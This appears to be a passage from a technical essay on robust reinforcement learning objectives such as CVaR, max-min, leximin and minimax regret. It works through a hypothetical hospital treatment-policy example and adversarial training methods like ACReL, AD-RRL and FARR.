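The first inequality holds because v_i is at least b − max(b − v_i, 0), and the second because w_i is at most p_i/α. So the adversary can't push the average below the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, whatever the threshold b. When b is the α-quantile, the adversary's best weights make the average equal that expression.

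Maximising CVaR is therefore the same max-min game with the added limit w_i ≤ p_i/α for every task. This form, known as the dual, shows that CVaR guarantees a minimum average score under limited errors in the task probabilities. For example, Policy B will average at least 45 for any mix of patients in which no type is more than five times as common as the hospital assumed. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) adds protection against errors in the transition probabilities by optimising the worst CVaR over a set of them.

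### Adversaries that learn

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues extended this result to whole episodes by showing that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget. The adversary that chooses these errors can change the transition probabilities at every step, so the objective accounts for both hard tasks and bad luck. Godbout and colleagues proposed ACReL, a method in which this adversary is a second agent that learns alongside the first.

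The adversary starts each episode with a budget of 1/α. After the agent chooses an action, the adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and multiplies each by a factor no larger than its remaining budget. The new probabilities must still sum to 1, and an impossible state stays impossible. The next state is then drawn from the new probabilities, and the budget is divided by that state's factor.

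Suppose α = 0.20, so the budget is 5, and the agent has a 10% chance of slipping. The adversary doubles that chance to 20%. If the agent slips, the budget halves to 2.5. If it doesn't, the budget grows to 5.625, because the adversary reduced the chance of staying upright from 90% to 80%. If the adversary could act only once, when chance picks the patient type, this would be the game with task weights described above.

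Because the budget covers the whole episode, the adversary can't do its worst at every step. Godbout and colleagues contrast this with the adversary of Pinto and colleagues, whose permitted force doesn't correspond to any particular tail level. In ACReL, a budget of η corresponds to α = 1/η. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy, the agent has the highest achievable CVaR. If the agent's expected return against its strongest permitted adversary is within ε of the equilibrium value, its CVaR is within ε of that maximum. The proof assumes that both players can represent their best policies and that the adversary can alter the simulator's transition probabilities. Godbout and colleagues also prove that training converges, but only under a convexity condition they acknowledge is restrictive.

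Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a small grid where the agent must walk to a goal past a pool of lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The agent has a 10% chance of taking a random step instead of the one it chose. The shortest path runs beside the lava, so a cautious agent should make a detour. They trained agents at α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01 and compared their routes with the exact CVaR-optimal ones. As α fell, the agents kept further from the lava. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer to the optimal route than IQN-CVaR, a leading method that learns the whole distribution of returns. At the other two levels, both methods were slightly too cautious.

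The adversary was most active at the start, where the agent is close to the lava. With a large budget, it also learned to make random steps less likely than normal in safe parts of the grid, which built up its budget for the stretch near the goal, where the lava is close again.

Most runs succeeded, but some runs of each method ended with poor policies. Godbout and colleagues suspect that those agents rarely found the goal and learned only to avoid the lava. This resembles EPOpt's difficulty with small tail levels. It is a weakness in a method meant for safety because the failures occurred on a tiny grid, with 5 million steps per run.

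*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) builds the adversary into a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each of these steps, the method, AD-RRL, also pushes the generated data, a whole trajectory of a simulated robot, towards a lower predicted return. The size of the push depends on α and is meant to keep any trajectory from becoming more than 1/α times as likely as before. The policy trains on the resulting trajectories, then collects new experience in the real training environment, which is used to update the model before the next round. Because the push relies on an approximation, the trajectories may not be exactly the worst fraction α.

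Foffano and colleagues trained each method in one fixed environment, then tested it after changing physical parameters such as mass, friction and gravity. In most of these tests, AD-RRL earned higher returns than the other methods, both robust and standard. It also did well under the original conditions. The table shows mean returns and standard errors under those conditions for AD-RRL, PolyGRAD (the diffusion method it builds on, which has no adversary) and M2TD3 (a max-min method).

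| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | 362 ± 14 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,117 ± 55 |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | 2,948 ± 599 |
| Reaching arm | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | −21.28 ± 5.75 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 635 ± 192 |

The comparison with PolyGRAD is more informative, because the adversary is the main difference between the two methods. It suggests that training on bad trajectories reduced performance little, if at all, under normal conditions. The comparison with M2TD3 is weak evidence about max-min in general, because M2TD3 probably failed to learn the task. It scored 362 on the hopper, while a standard method with no protection against changed conditions scored 2,999.

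AD-RRL's performance still fell in some environments when the physics changed drastically. Foffano and colleagues suspect the cause is that the model generates only trajectories that are plausible under the original physics. The dual form has the same limit, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero. CVaR can therefore prepare a policy for events that the designer considers unlikely, but not for events that have zero probability under the model.

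### Can a tail average hide a rare disaster?

The metabolic disorder has almost no effect on CVaR, which spared thousands of patients from policy C but can also lead to choices that look much worse. Suppose a new drug raised the scores of patients with the disorder from 4 to 100 under policy B, but its side effects lowered every frail patient's score by 0.1. At α = 0.20, the benefit to patients with the disorder would raise CVaR by about 0.04, while the side effects would lower it by about 0.08. A hospital that maximised CVaR would therefore reject the drug, but one that used max-min would accept it.

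The hospital can respond by lowering α. A task in the tail with probability p has a weight of p/α, so at α = 0.001 the rare patients make up a tenth of the tail. The drug would then raise the CVaR of policy B from 54.4 to 59.9. To also protect the larger group of frail patients, the hospital can combine CVaR at several levels, which Sarykalin and colleagues call mixed CVaR. With half the weight on α = 0.20 and half on α = 0.001, the hospital would still accept the drug.

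CVaR also depends on how bad a disaster is, if the returns reflect it. When the lowest possible return is 0, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 can lower CVaR at α = 0.20 by at most 0.05. But some errors harm more than one patient. If a contaminated batch of medicine killed 1,000 people, a return of −100,000 would be more fitting than 0. An equally rare event with that return would lower CVaR by about 50 and leave the quantile unchanged.

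A high CVaR limits how common disasters can be. If a share p of patients has a value of 0 and nobody exceeds 100, CVaR is at most 100(α − p)/α. A CVaR of 45 at α = 0.20 therefore means that at most 11% of patients have a value of 0. But the bound is too loose to rule out very rare disasters, because guaranteeing that fewer than one patient in 10,000 had a value of 0 would require a CVaR above 99.95 at the same α.

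Lowering α works only if the disaster appears in training and someone has a reasonable estimate of its probability. With 240 random episodes per iteration, as in EPOpt, a one-in-10,000 task appears about once in 42 iterations. If experts know a disaster is possible but can't say whether its probability is one in 10,000 or one in 50, they have no sound way to choose its weight in the tail. Max-min is then the safer choice, as long as some policy can prevent the disaster.

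## When a fatal outcome cannot be avoided

In the original hospital, no policy can save the untreatable patients. Greenberg and colleagues use cases like this to argue against max-min. They write that some medical treatments cannot prevent a fatal outcome, so optimising the minimum return "might not provide any meaningful result", and they propose CVaR instead. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) cites the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 view that max-min is far too pessimistic, and explains that max-min concentrates on cases where all policies do poorly.

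Unavoidable deaths are common in medicine. For *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019), clinicians reviewed the records of 568 adults who died in six US hospitals or left them for hospice care. Of these, 300 had sepsis, in which an infection damages the organs. The reviewers judged that better hospital care was unlikely to have prevented 264 of those 300 deaths. On admission, 40% of the patients already had an end-stage illness. The study left out patients who survived, so it doesn't show what share of all sepsis patients could not have been saved. The share of unpreventable deaths may also be lower at a typical hospital. A commentary cited in *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths* points out that the six hospitals followed treatment guidelines much more closely than most.

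### Why every policy ties

Greenberg and colleagues give no proof, but a short one exists. Let L be the lowest possible value, and suppose that every policy π has the value L on task k. The minimum over all tasks can't be higher than the value on task k, and no value is below L, so

L ≤ min over i of J_i(π) ≤ J_k(π) = L.

The minimum is therefore L for every policy. The proof doesn't depend on the task probabilities, so one hopeless patient in a million has the same effect as one in twenty. Values on the other tasks don't matter either. Max-min ranks all policies equally, including Policy C, which barely treats anyone, and a policy that kills every patient.

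A hopeless task makes every policy tie under max-min only if its value is the lowest possible. Suppose untreatable patients always lived for a few more months, with a value of 10 under every policy. The minimum would then be 10 under A and B, and 5 under C because of its frail patients. Max-min would rule out C but still rank A and B equally, because differences above the hopeless task's value don't affect the minimum.

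*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an even smaller example. An agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. For any other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing it gives a return of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

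They also tested which of several tied policies PRISM, a standard tool, returns. The task was to find the quickest way across a slippery grid. For each direction, the agent could choose between an action with a known chance of slipping and another whose chance was uncertain but never higher. The two actions had the same worst case, and PRISM mostly kept whichever the model listed first. On a grid of 100 states, its policy used the better action in 90% of states when the model listed that action first, and in 22% when the model listed it second. A hospital with tied policies could likewise end up with C because of the order in which someone entered them.

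They discard any tied policy that another policy dominates, meaning the other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. To find an undominated policy, their algorithm selects the one with the highest best case among the policies with the best worst case, with further steps if a tie remains. On the grids, adding the best-case calculation less than doubled the running time.

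In the hospital example, the remedy would eliminate C, because both A and B dominate it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the best-case step would break the tie. It would select A because A's ordinary patients score 90, and would give frail patients no protection.

Ties also arise for other objectives and other kinds of uncertainty. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds that minimising the largest regret, the gap between a policy's value on a task and the best achievable there, also gives no reason to prefer one tied policy over another. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, consider designers who model an unknown environment with a probability distribution. They call worst-case analysis "non-sensical" if the distribution allows arbitrarily bad rewards, as a bell curve does, because the worst case then has no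 lower limit under any policy.

### When one point decides

After an exact tie, the hospital can still choose B on other grounds. A near-tie is more dangerous, because max-min then ranks one policy above the other. Suppose policy D moves nearly all staff and equipment to the untreatable patients. One in 100 of them now recovers fully, which gives the group a value of 1, while everyone else has a value of 2.

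| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreatable (5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frail (15%) | 20 | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary (80%) | 90 | 75 | 10 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 75 | 69 | 8.75 | 1.95 |
| CVaR at α = 0.20 | 15 | 45 | 3.75 | 1.75 |

Max-min selects D because its worst score is 1 rather than 0. Across 10,000 patients, D scores 500 points more in total than B for the untreatable, but 87,000 fewer for the frail and 584,000 fewer for ordinary patients.

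Economists know this objection from the debate over John Rawls's theory of justice, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that under this rule any benefit to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to others that doesn't leave them worst off instead. His example, also medical, was of procedures that keep people barely alive but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Rawls's answer was that such cases don't occur in practice, because the prospects of the better-off and the worst-off rise together. Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can cut both taxes on the rich and welfare payments. He added that if Rawls were right, maximising the minimum and maximising the sum would lead to the same policies. Policy D is the kind of case that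 Rawls said doesn't occur in practice.

Agents can learn such policies in practice. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a goal it couldn't see on a small platform surrounded by lava. Each step before reaching the goal cost 1 point, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into the lava cost 15 points and ended the episode. An adversary chose the goal's location, which could be in the lava. In that case, the agent lost 20 points if it searched the platform until time ran out, but only about 15 if it jumped into the lava at once. The max-min agent learned to jump immediately, so it failed even when the goal was reachable.

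Measurement error can also create a near-tie. Suppose the hospital tries each policy on 200 untreatable patients, and one patient under policy C turns out to have a milder disease and recovers fully. The estimated value of C for this group rises from 0 to 0.5, and max-min selects C over A and B.

### What CVaR does with hopeless tasks

CVaR is also the same for every policy if its tail contains only tasks on which every policy gets the lowest possible value. Let that value be 0, and let p₀, the unavoidable share, be the total probability of these tasks. If the tail fraction α is at or below p₀, CVaR is 0 for every policy.

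If α is above p₀, the tail also includes some of the remaining tasks. The quantile q(γ) is 0 up to γ = p₀. Beyond that point, it equals the quantile of the remaining tasks at level (γ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), because those tasks make up 1 − p₀ of the total. With q_r for their quantiles, CVaR_r for their CVaR and β = (α − p₀)/(1 − p₀), the quantile formula for CVaR becomes

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫_{p₀}^α q(γ) dγ = ((1 − p₀)/α) ∫₀^β q_r(u) du = (1 − p₀/α) · CVaR_r(β).

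The last step holds because the integral of q_r up to β is β · CVaR_r(β), and (1 − p₀)β = α − p₀.

For policy B at α = 0.20, p₀ is 0.05, so the first factor is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. The level β is 0.15/0.95 (about 15.8%), exactly the share of frail patients among those the hospital can treat. Their value is 60, so the tail average is 0.75 × 60 = 45, as before.

The factor 1 − p₀/α is positive and the same for every policy. CVaR at level α therefore ranks policies exactly as CVaR at level β does when computed without the hopeless tasks. In the game between learner and adversary, the adversary puts a share p₀/α of its weight on tasks where the policy makes no difference, leaving the rest for the other tasks.

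The same calculation explains why B beats A at tail levels between 0.05 and 0.60. For α between 0.05 and 0.20, the frail are the only treatable patients in the tail. CVaR is then (1 − 0.05/α) × 60 under B and (1 − 0.05/α) × 20 under A, so B is ahead. Above 0.20, the tail also includes ordinary patients, and multiplying CVaR by α gives

- under A: 0.15 × 20 + 90(α − 0.20)
- under B: 0.15 × 60 + 75(α − 0.20).

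B starts 6 points ahead and loses 15(α − 0.20) of that lead, so A catches up at α = 0.60.

Policy D has the best CVaR only when almost everyone in the tail is untreatable. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is 1 and B's is 0. Once α exceeds about 0.051, the few frail patients in the tail are enough to give B the higher CVaR.

Hopeless tasks also make CVaR more cautious than its level suggests, because β is always smaller than α. If 5% of patients are untreatable and a hospital board chooses α = 0.10, the ranking of policies depends on the worst-off 5.3% of treatable patients, not the worst-off tenth. To judge policies by the worst-off fifth of treatable patients, the board would need α = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. If 21% of patients were untreatable, every policy would tie at α = 0.20.

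The formula assumes that policies score exactly the same on the hopeless tasks. If they differ even slightly and such tasks are common, CVaR can fail as badly as max-min. In the lava experiment, an agent trained on the average over all goals also learned to jump, because most of the possible goals were in the lava. CVaR would not have helped at any tail level. Jumping loses about 15 points wherever the goal is, so its CVaR is about the same as its mean. Every other policy had a lower mean, and a policy's CVaR is never above its mean.

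Greenberg and colleagues' theorem about training on CVaR doesn't cover completely hopeless tasks either, because it assumes that returns within each task vary continuously. This excludes a group of patients who all score exactly 0. The derivation above averages quantiles and doesn't require that assumption.

### Hopeless tasks and chance deaths

Not every death means that a task is hopeless. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, separate the two possibilities with a simple reward: −1 if the patient dies, 0 otherwise, and no discounting. The best achievable value after a treatment is then the lowest achievable probability of death, with a minus sign. They split that probability into three parts:

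lowest probability of death = P_D + F_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient dies later by chance, despite the best possible treatment from then on. Every treatment has a value of exactly −1 in a dead end, while in any other state at least one treatment leaves some chance of survival.

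Averaging within each task makes use of that difference. Suppose again that frail patients either die, for a return of 0, or reach 100, and that 80% of them die under policy A and 40% under B. The worst individual return is 0 under both policies, so maximising it would leave A and B tied even without any untreatable patients. The average return for frail patients is 20 under A and 60 under B, so max-min on the task averages selects B. For patients who always die, the average is 0 under both policies, so averaging can't rank them either.

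CVaR of individual returns is less sensitive to chance deaths than the worst return, but its tail still has to extend beyond the deaths that no policy prevents if it is to distinguish between policies. In the full hospital, 11% of patients die under policy B, at least 17% under A, and at least 19% under C. If α is 0.11 or less, the tail consists entirely of deaths under all three policies, so they tie. At α = 0.15, the tail includes some survivors under B but none under A or C, so B has the highest CVaR.

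Whether a death counts as chance or as part of a hopeless task depends on how finely the designer divides the tasks. Suppose doctors discover that the 40% of frail patients who die under B all carry a gene that makes their disease fatal under any policy. If the designer lists the carriers as a separate task, that task is hopeless and p₀ rises from 5% to 11%, though nothing has changed for any patient. Max-min could distinguish A from B on the original two treatable groups, but adding the carriers to that list would make every policy tie. B's CVaR at α = 0.20 would fall from 45 to 33.75 but would still be higher than A's.

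### Leaving out the hopeless tasks

The simplest defence of max-min is to remove hopeless tasks from the list, as the hospital did by referring untreatable patients to palliative care. Max-min then selects B.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) offer theoretical support in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. They start from axioms that John Milnor proposed in 1954 to justify max-min. The only axiom that compares outcomes across states says that the labels of the states shouldn't affect the choice, and it works only if the same outcomes are possible in different states. When every outcome in the bad states is worse than every outcome in the good ones, the axioms also permit a rule that ignores the bad states. In their example, one option yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and the other yields 1 and 10. Max-min favours the second option, but ignoring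 the bad state favours the first.

This helps with the exact tie but probably not with policy D. An untreatable patient can only score 0, so this group's range of possible values overlaps the other groups' ranges at one point at most, and the axioms then don't require max-min. Once D can raise the value to 1, the ranges overlap at more than one point, since a bad enough policy could also bring frail or ordinary patients down to 0. Puppe and Schlag prove that, with such an overlap and one extra axiom, max-min is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms, so leaving out untreatable patients would violate at least one of them.

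A designer can still exclude such tasks by setting a threshold. Lanier and colleagues count a task as feasible if some policy can achieve an expected return of at least λ on it. In their method, FARR, an adversary looks for the tasks on which the agent does worst, but receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one. In their example, a robot must decide whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. A failed attempt loses points, so a robot trained with the max-min objective never tries. When the adversary receives a penalty of 500 for using the locked cabinet, it puts the bowl in the harder of the other two, and the robot learns to fetch it.

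On the lava platform, FARR had the best worst-case result across the goals outside the lava. Lanier and colleagues also tested it on three simulated robots, where an adversary could choose sideways forces strong enough to make the task practically impossible. Plain max-min training failed consistently because the adversary kept choosing such forces. FARR worked at all three thresholds they tried for each robot.

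Someone has to choose the threshold, though, and one that is too high removes the people max-min is supposed to protect. In the hospital example, any λ above 1 and up to 60 removes the untreatable patients and leads to policy B, even if D is available. At λ = 1 or below, D makes the untreatable patients count as feasible, and max-min selects D. At λ = 61, the frail patients are also removed, because no policy gets them above 60, and max-min selects A, which is best for the ordinary patients.

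### Comparing the next-worst task

Another option is to keep every task on the list and break ties with leximin. If two policies tie on their worst task, leximin compares their second-worst tasks, then their third-worst if those also tie, and so on. It needs no task probabilities. Sorted from worst to best, the values are 0, 60 and 75 under B; 0, 20 and 90 under A; and 0, 5 and 10 under C. Leximin therefore ranks B first, then A, then C, which protects the frail in a way the best-case tie-breaker does not.

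But leximin still chooses policy D, because it compares second-worst tasks only when the worst are exactly tied, and D wins the worst-task comparison by 1 to 0. Abate and colleagues have the same problem with their tie-breaker, and they leave to future work the case where policies' worst outcomes are close but not equal.

A natural fix is to treat small differences as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for agents with several objectives ranked by priority. Its method keeps all policies within a tolerance ε of the best on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second, and so on. Here, the first objective would be the lowest task value, the second the next-lowest, and so on. With a tolerance of 1, all four policies remain after the first step, and the second step selects B.

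With this repair, the choice between two policies can depend on which other policies are available. Suppose the hospital also considers a policy E, with a value of 1.5 for every type of patient. The highest minimum is now 1.5, so policies A, B and C, with a minimum of 0, fall outside the tolerance. D and E remain, and D is chosen because its second-lowest value is 2. Adding E has switched the decision from B to D, even though E itself isn't chosen. CVaR avoids this problem because it gives each policy a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives. With a larger tolerance, B would still be chosen after E is added, but a policy with a slightly higher minimum than E's would rule B out again. A larger tolerance would also ignore larger real gains for the worst-off patients.

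### Testing whether a failure is avoidable

Leaving out hopeless tasks requires knowing which ones they are. The usual test is to train a specialist, a policy that learns only one task and doesn't have to compromise with the others:

1. Take one task from the list and train a new policy on it alone.
2. Repeat the training several times from different random starts.
3. Run each trained policy on new episodes of the task and average its returns.
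4. Compare the results with the lowest possible value, or with a chosen threshold λ.
5. Repeat for every other task.

If a specialist does better than the lowest possible value, the task isn't hopeless, because at least one policy doesn't fail there. If the specialist fails, the task may still be solvable. Training may have been too short, used poor settings, or never come across the rare sequence of actions that works. Lanier and colleagues define feasibility by what the best possible policy can achieve, but in practice they have to estimate it from trained policies.

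For their robots, they tested 121 combinations of force settings with seven training runs each, or 847 runs per robot, using the same training settings as for the main agent. They judged whether a combination was feasible by the average of its seven final returns. One good policy, confirmed on new episodes, is enough to prove that a task is feasible, but an average can hide it. If one run reached 1,000 and the other six scored 0, the average would be about 143, which is below 200, the lowest threshold for two of the robots.

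Proving that a task is hopeless requires ruling out every policy, which is possible when the rules of the environment are known and simple. On the lava platform, Lanier and colleagues could calculate exactly which goals were feasible.

Hospitals can't do this, and they can't train specialists by trial and error on patients. Fatemi and colleagues instead looked for dead ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They trained one neural network to estimate the lowest achievable risk of death and another to estimate the best achievable chance of recovery. The second network is a check on the first, because either can be wrong. Such networks tend to overestimate values, which makes this method more likely to miss a dead end than to raise a false alarm. But the records contain only treatments that doctors gave, so they can't show that an untried treatment would fail.

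Some dead ends also result from earlier decisions. Fatemi and colleagues found that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases 24 hours before death. If testing starts in a patient's last hours, the case may look hopeless even though a better policy would have saved that patient on the first day, so the specialist has to start at the beginning of the task.

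Human judgements of preventability have similar limits. Rhee and colleagues asked their reviewers to assume that every treatment in the current guidelines was available, and to consider only what doctors could have known at the time. A death counted as unpreventable if it was caused by an unusual organism that doctors identified only after extensive tests, but a faster test could change that judgement. Reviewers also rated preventability on a six-point scale, and the 264 deaths include some that they rated only as "unlikely to be preventable".

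Testing tasks separately can also miss a conflict between them. For example, two diseases might have identical symptoms, and each of two drugs might cure one disease and kill patients with the other. A policy specialised for one disease cures every patient who has it, so each task has a value of 100 when tested alone. But if the hospital must always give the same drug, its worst task value is 0 whichever drug it chooses. Max-min can rank one policy above another only if the hospital may choose at random. A coin toss then gives each group an expected value of 50.

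Even with perfect records, if none of 100 patients survives a treatment, the true survival rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. With a return of 100 for each survivor, a 3% survival rate would give a task value of 3, more than policy D achieves for untreatable patients. The data therefore can't distinguish an exact tie from a near-tie, although max-min treats them very differently.

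CVaR needs less information than max-min, because the hospital doesn't have to decide which patients are untreatable, as long as it is confident that their total share is well below α. It can keep these patients on its list without affecting how CVaR ranks its options. If someone later finds a treatment for them, the hospital's CVaR rises, whereas the score of a max-min hospital that had removed them would not change.

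## Other objectives that restore a ranking

CVaR can ignore hopeless tasks when comparing policies because they add the same finite amount to every policy's score. If death counts as infinitely bad, CVaR can't rank the policies, and neither can the minimum. Some researchers have therefore looked for other objectives. One gives failure a finite penalty, another puts survival ahead of everything else, and a third compares each policy with the best result any policy could have achieved.

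### An infinite price on death

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies agents that have to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. This rules out dead ends, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot that can't climb. It also rules out the paper's example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. If death has infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost, so a careful climb scores no better than a reckless one.

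CVaR has the same problem at every tail level α. When outcomes are measured as costs instead of returns, the tail contains the highest costs, so deaths enter it first. If a policy has a probability p > 0 of death, deaths make up the whole tail when α ≤ p and a share p/α of it when α is larger. The average over the tail is infinite in both cases.

Referring the untreatable patients elsewhere wouldn't help a hospital that assigned death a return of minus infinity. Some frail patients die by chance even under policy B, so their expected return would also be minus infinity.

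### A finite penalty or strict priority

Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to restore a ranking. One is to assign a finite penalty K to failure. This suits cases like their example, in which someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a much cheaper airline connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice.

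Charging K only when the agent reaches a dead end has an odd effect. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so a state with some hope scores worse than one with none. To prevent this, the agent may give up in any state and pay K. The lowest expected cost J(s) from state s then satisfies

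J(s) = min{ K, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] },

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Giving up works like one more action that ends the episode at a cost of K. Standard planning methods can therefore solve the problem without a list of dead ends.

The second repair keeps the penalty infinite but ranks policies by two criteria in strict order. The agent first maximises its probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed.

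The penalty rule and the ordered rule can lead to different choices. For example, an agent may have one action that costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and another that costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The ordered rule selects the safe action. The penalty rule does too if the penalty is above 4. At a penalty of 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the penalty rule is indifferent between a 50% and a 100% chance of success. Between 2 and 4 it selects the risky action, and below 2 the agent gives up at once.

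Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a finite penalty above which the two rules have exactly the same optimal policies. They know of no principled way to find this threshold, but say that a large enough penalty is usually easy to guess from the problem.

They tested this on 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both rules every time, and computing it was at least ten times faster than solving the ordered problem directly. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5. Without extra routines that recognised most dead ends early, the penalty method took orders of magnitude longer.

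### What a price on death decides

The hospital's returns already give death a finite penalty, since dying scores 0 and full recovery 100. To see how the size of the penalty affects the choice of policy, suppose the hospital lowers the return for death to −x and maximises the mean. As before, 80% of frail patients die under policy A and 40% under B, and the rest reach 100. Suppose also that no ordinary patient dies under A or B, and that under policy D, which moves nearly everything to the untreatable, all frail and ordinary patients barely survive, with a return of 2 each.

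| Policy | Deaths | Mean if death scores 0 | Mean if death scores −500 | Mean if death scores −2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 75 | −10 | −265 |
| B | 11% | 69 | 14 | −151 |
| D | 4.95% | 1.95 | −22.8 | −97 |

Policy A has the highest mean while x is below 100, B between 100 and about 1,108, and D above that. Policy C never has the highest mean, because more patients die under it than under B and its survivors do worse.

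The hospital can therefore arrive at policy B with any price in the right range. But it has to accept that, if giving up is an option, it would stop treating any patient whose expected cost of treatment reached the price of a death. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, considers a similar choice between an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients and a milder one that spares a minority from harm. He suggests that it might be better still to let patients decide.

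Giving survival strict priority avoids having to weigh deaths against survivors' health, but it selects policy D. Nothing that happens to survivors can outweigh a difference in the number of deaths, so the rule gives up the good health of most patients to prevent 6 deaths in every 100. It would do the same to prevent one death in a million. Arrow's objection to Rawls applies here too, with the probability of survival in place of the position of the worst-off.

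Both repairs also need the patient shares, because the mean and the overall survival rate depend on them. A finite penalty alone doesn't repair max-min, since policies A, B and C would tie at −x instead of at 0.

### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret needs neither a price on death nor the patient shares. The regret of a policy on a task is the gap between the best value that any available policy achieves there and the value of the policy itself:

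regret_i(π) = [ max over π′ of J_i(π′) ] − J_i(π).

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret over all tasks is as small as possible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule to Savage, who criticised max-min. In the original hospital example, minimax regret clearly ranks the policies.

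| Patient type | Best value | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreatable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frail | 60 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| Ordinary | 90 | 0 | 15 | 80 |
| Largest regret | | 40 | 15 | 80 |

The hospital chooses policy B. If every policy has the same value on a task, that value is the best achievable, so every policy has a regret of 0 there. Regret is never negative, so the task can't affect the maximum regret. This holds whether or not the common value is the lowest possible, unlike the tie under max-min.

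Near-ties also do little harm when policies are ranked by regret. If the hospital gains policy D as an option, the best value for untreatable patients rises from 0 to 1, so A, B and C each have a regret of 1 for those patients. D has a regret of 58 for frail patients and 88 for ordinary ones, so it ranks last, although max-min ranked it first.

Minimising the largest regret also avoids the problems that the rare metabolic disorder caused for both main objectives. Patients with the disorder score 4 under policy B and 10 under C, so B has a regret of 6 on them. B's largest regret is still 15, so the hospital keeps B, whereas under max-min it switched to C. The hospital also accepts the drug that raises these patients' scores to 100 and lowers each frail patient's score by 0.1 points, although it rejected the drug under CVaR at α = 0.20. The drug keeps the largest regret at 15, while B without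 it would have a regret of 96 on patients with the disorder.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks whose outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures. Suppose that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of values within either group, and that some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible. Minimax regret then selects such a policy. The hospital satisfies these conditions under policies A, B and C if success means a value of at least 60. Successes range from 60 to 90 and failures from 0 to 20, so a policy that fails on a treatable type has a regret of at least 40, while one that never does has a regret of at most 30.

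Their examples show that neither max-min nor the mean has this property. In one, a policy scores 0 on both of two tasks, and another scores 100 on the first task and −1 on the second. Max-min selects the policy that scores 0, to avoid losing one point on a task where success is impossible. In the other, one policy scores 75 on each of five tasks, which counts as success. Each of five rivals scores 100 on four tasks and 0 on one, which differs between rivals. The rivals have a mean of 80, so maximising the mean selects a policy that fails on one task. Minimax regret selects the policy that always scores 75, because its largest regret is 25 and each rival's is 100.

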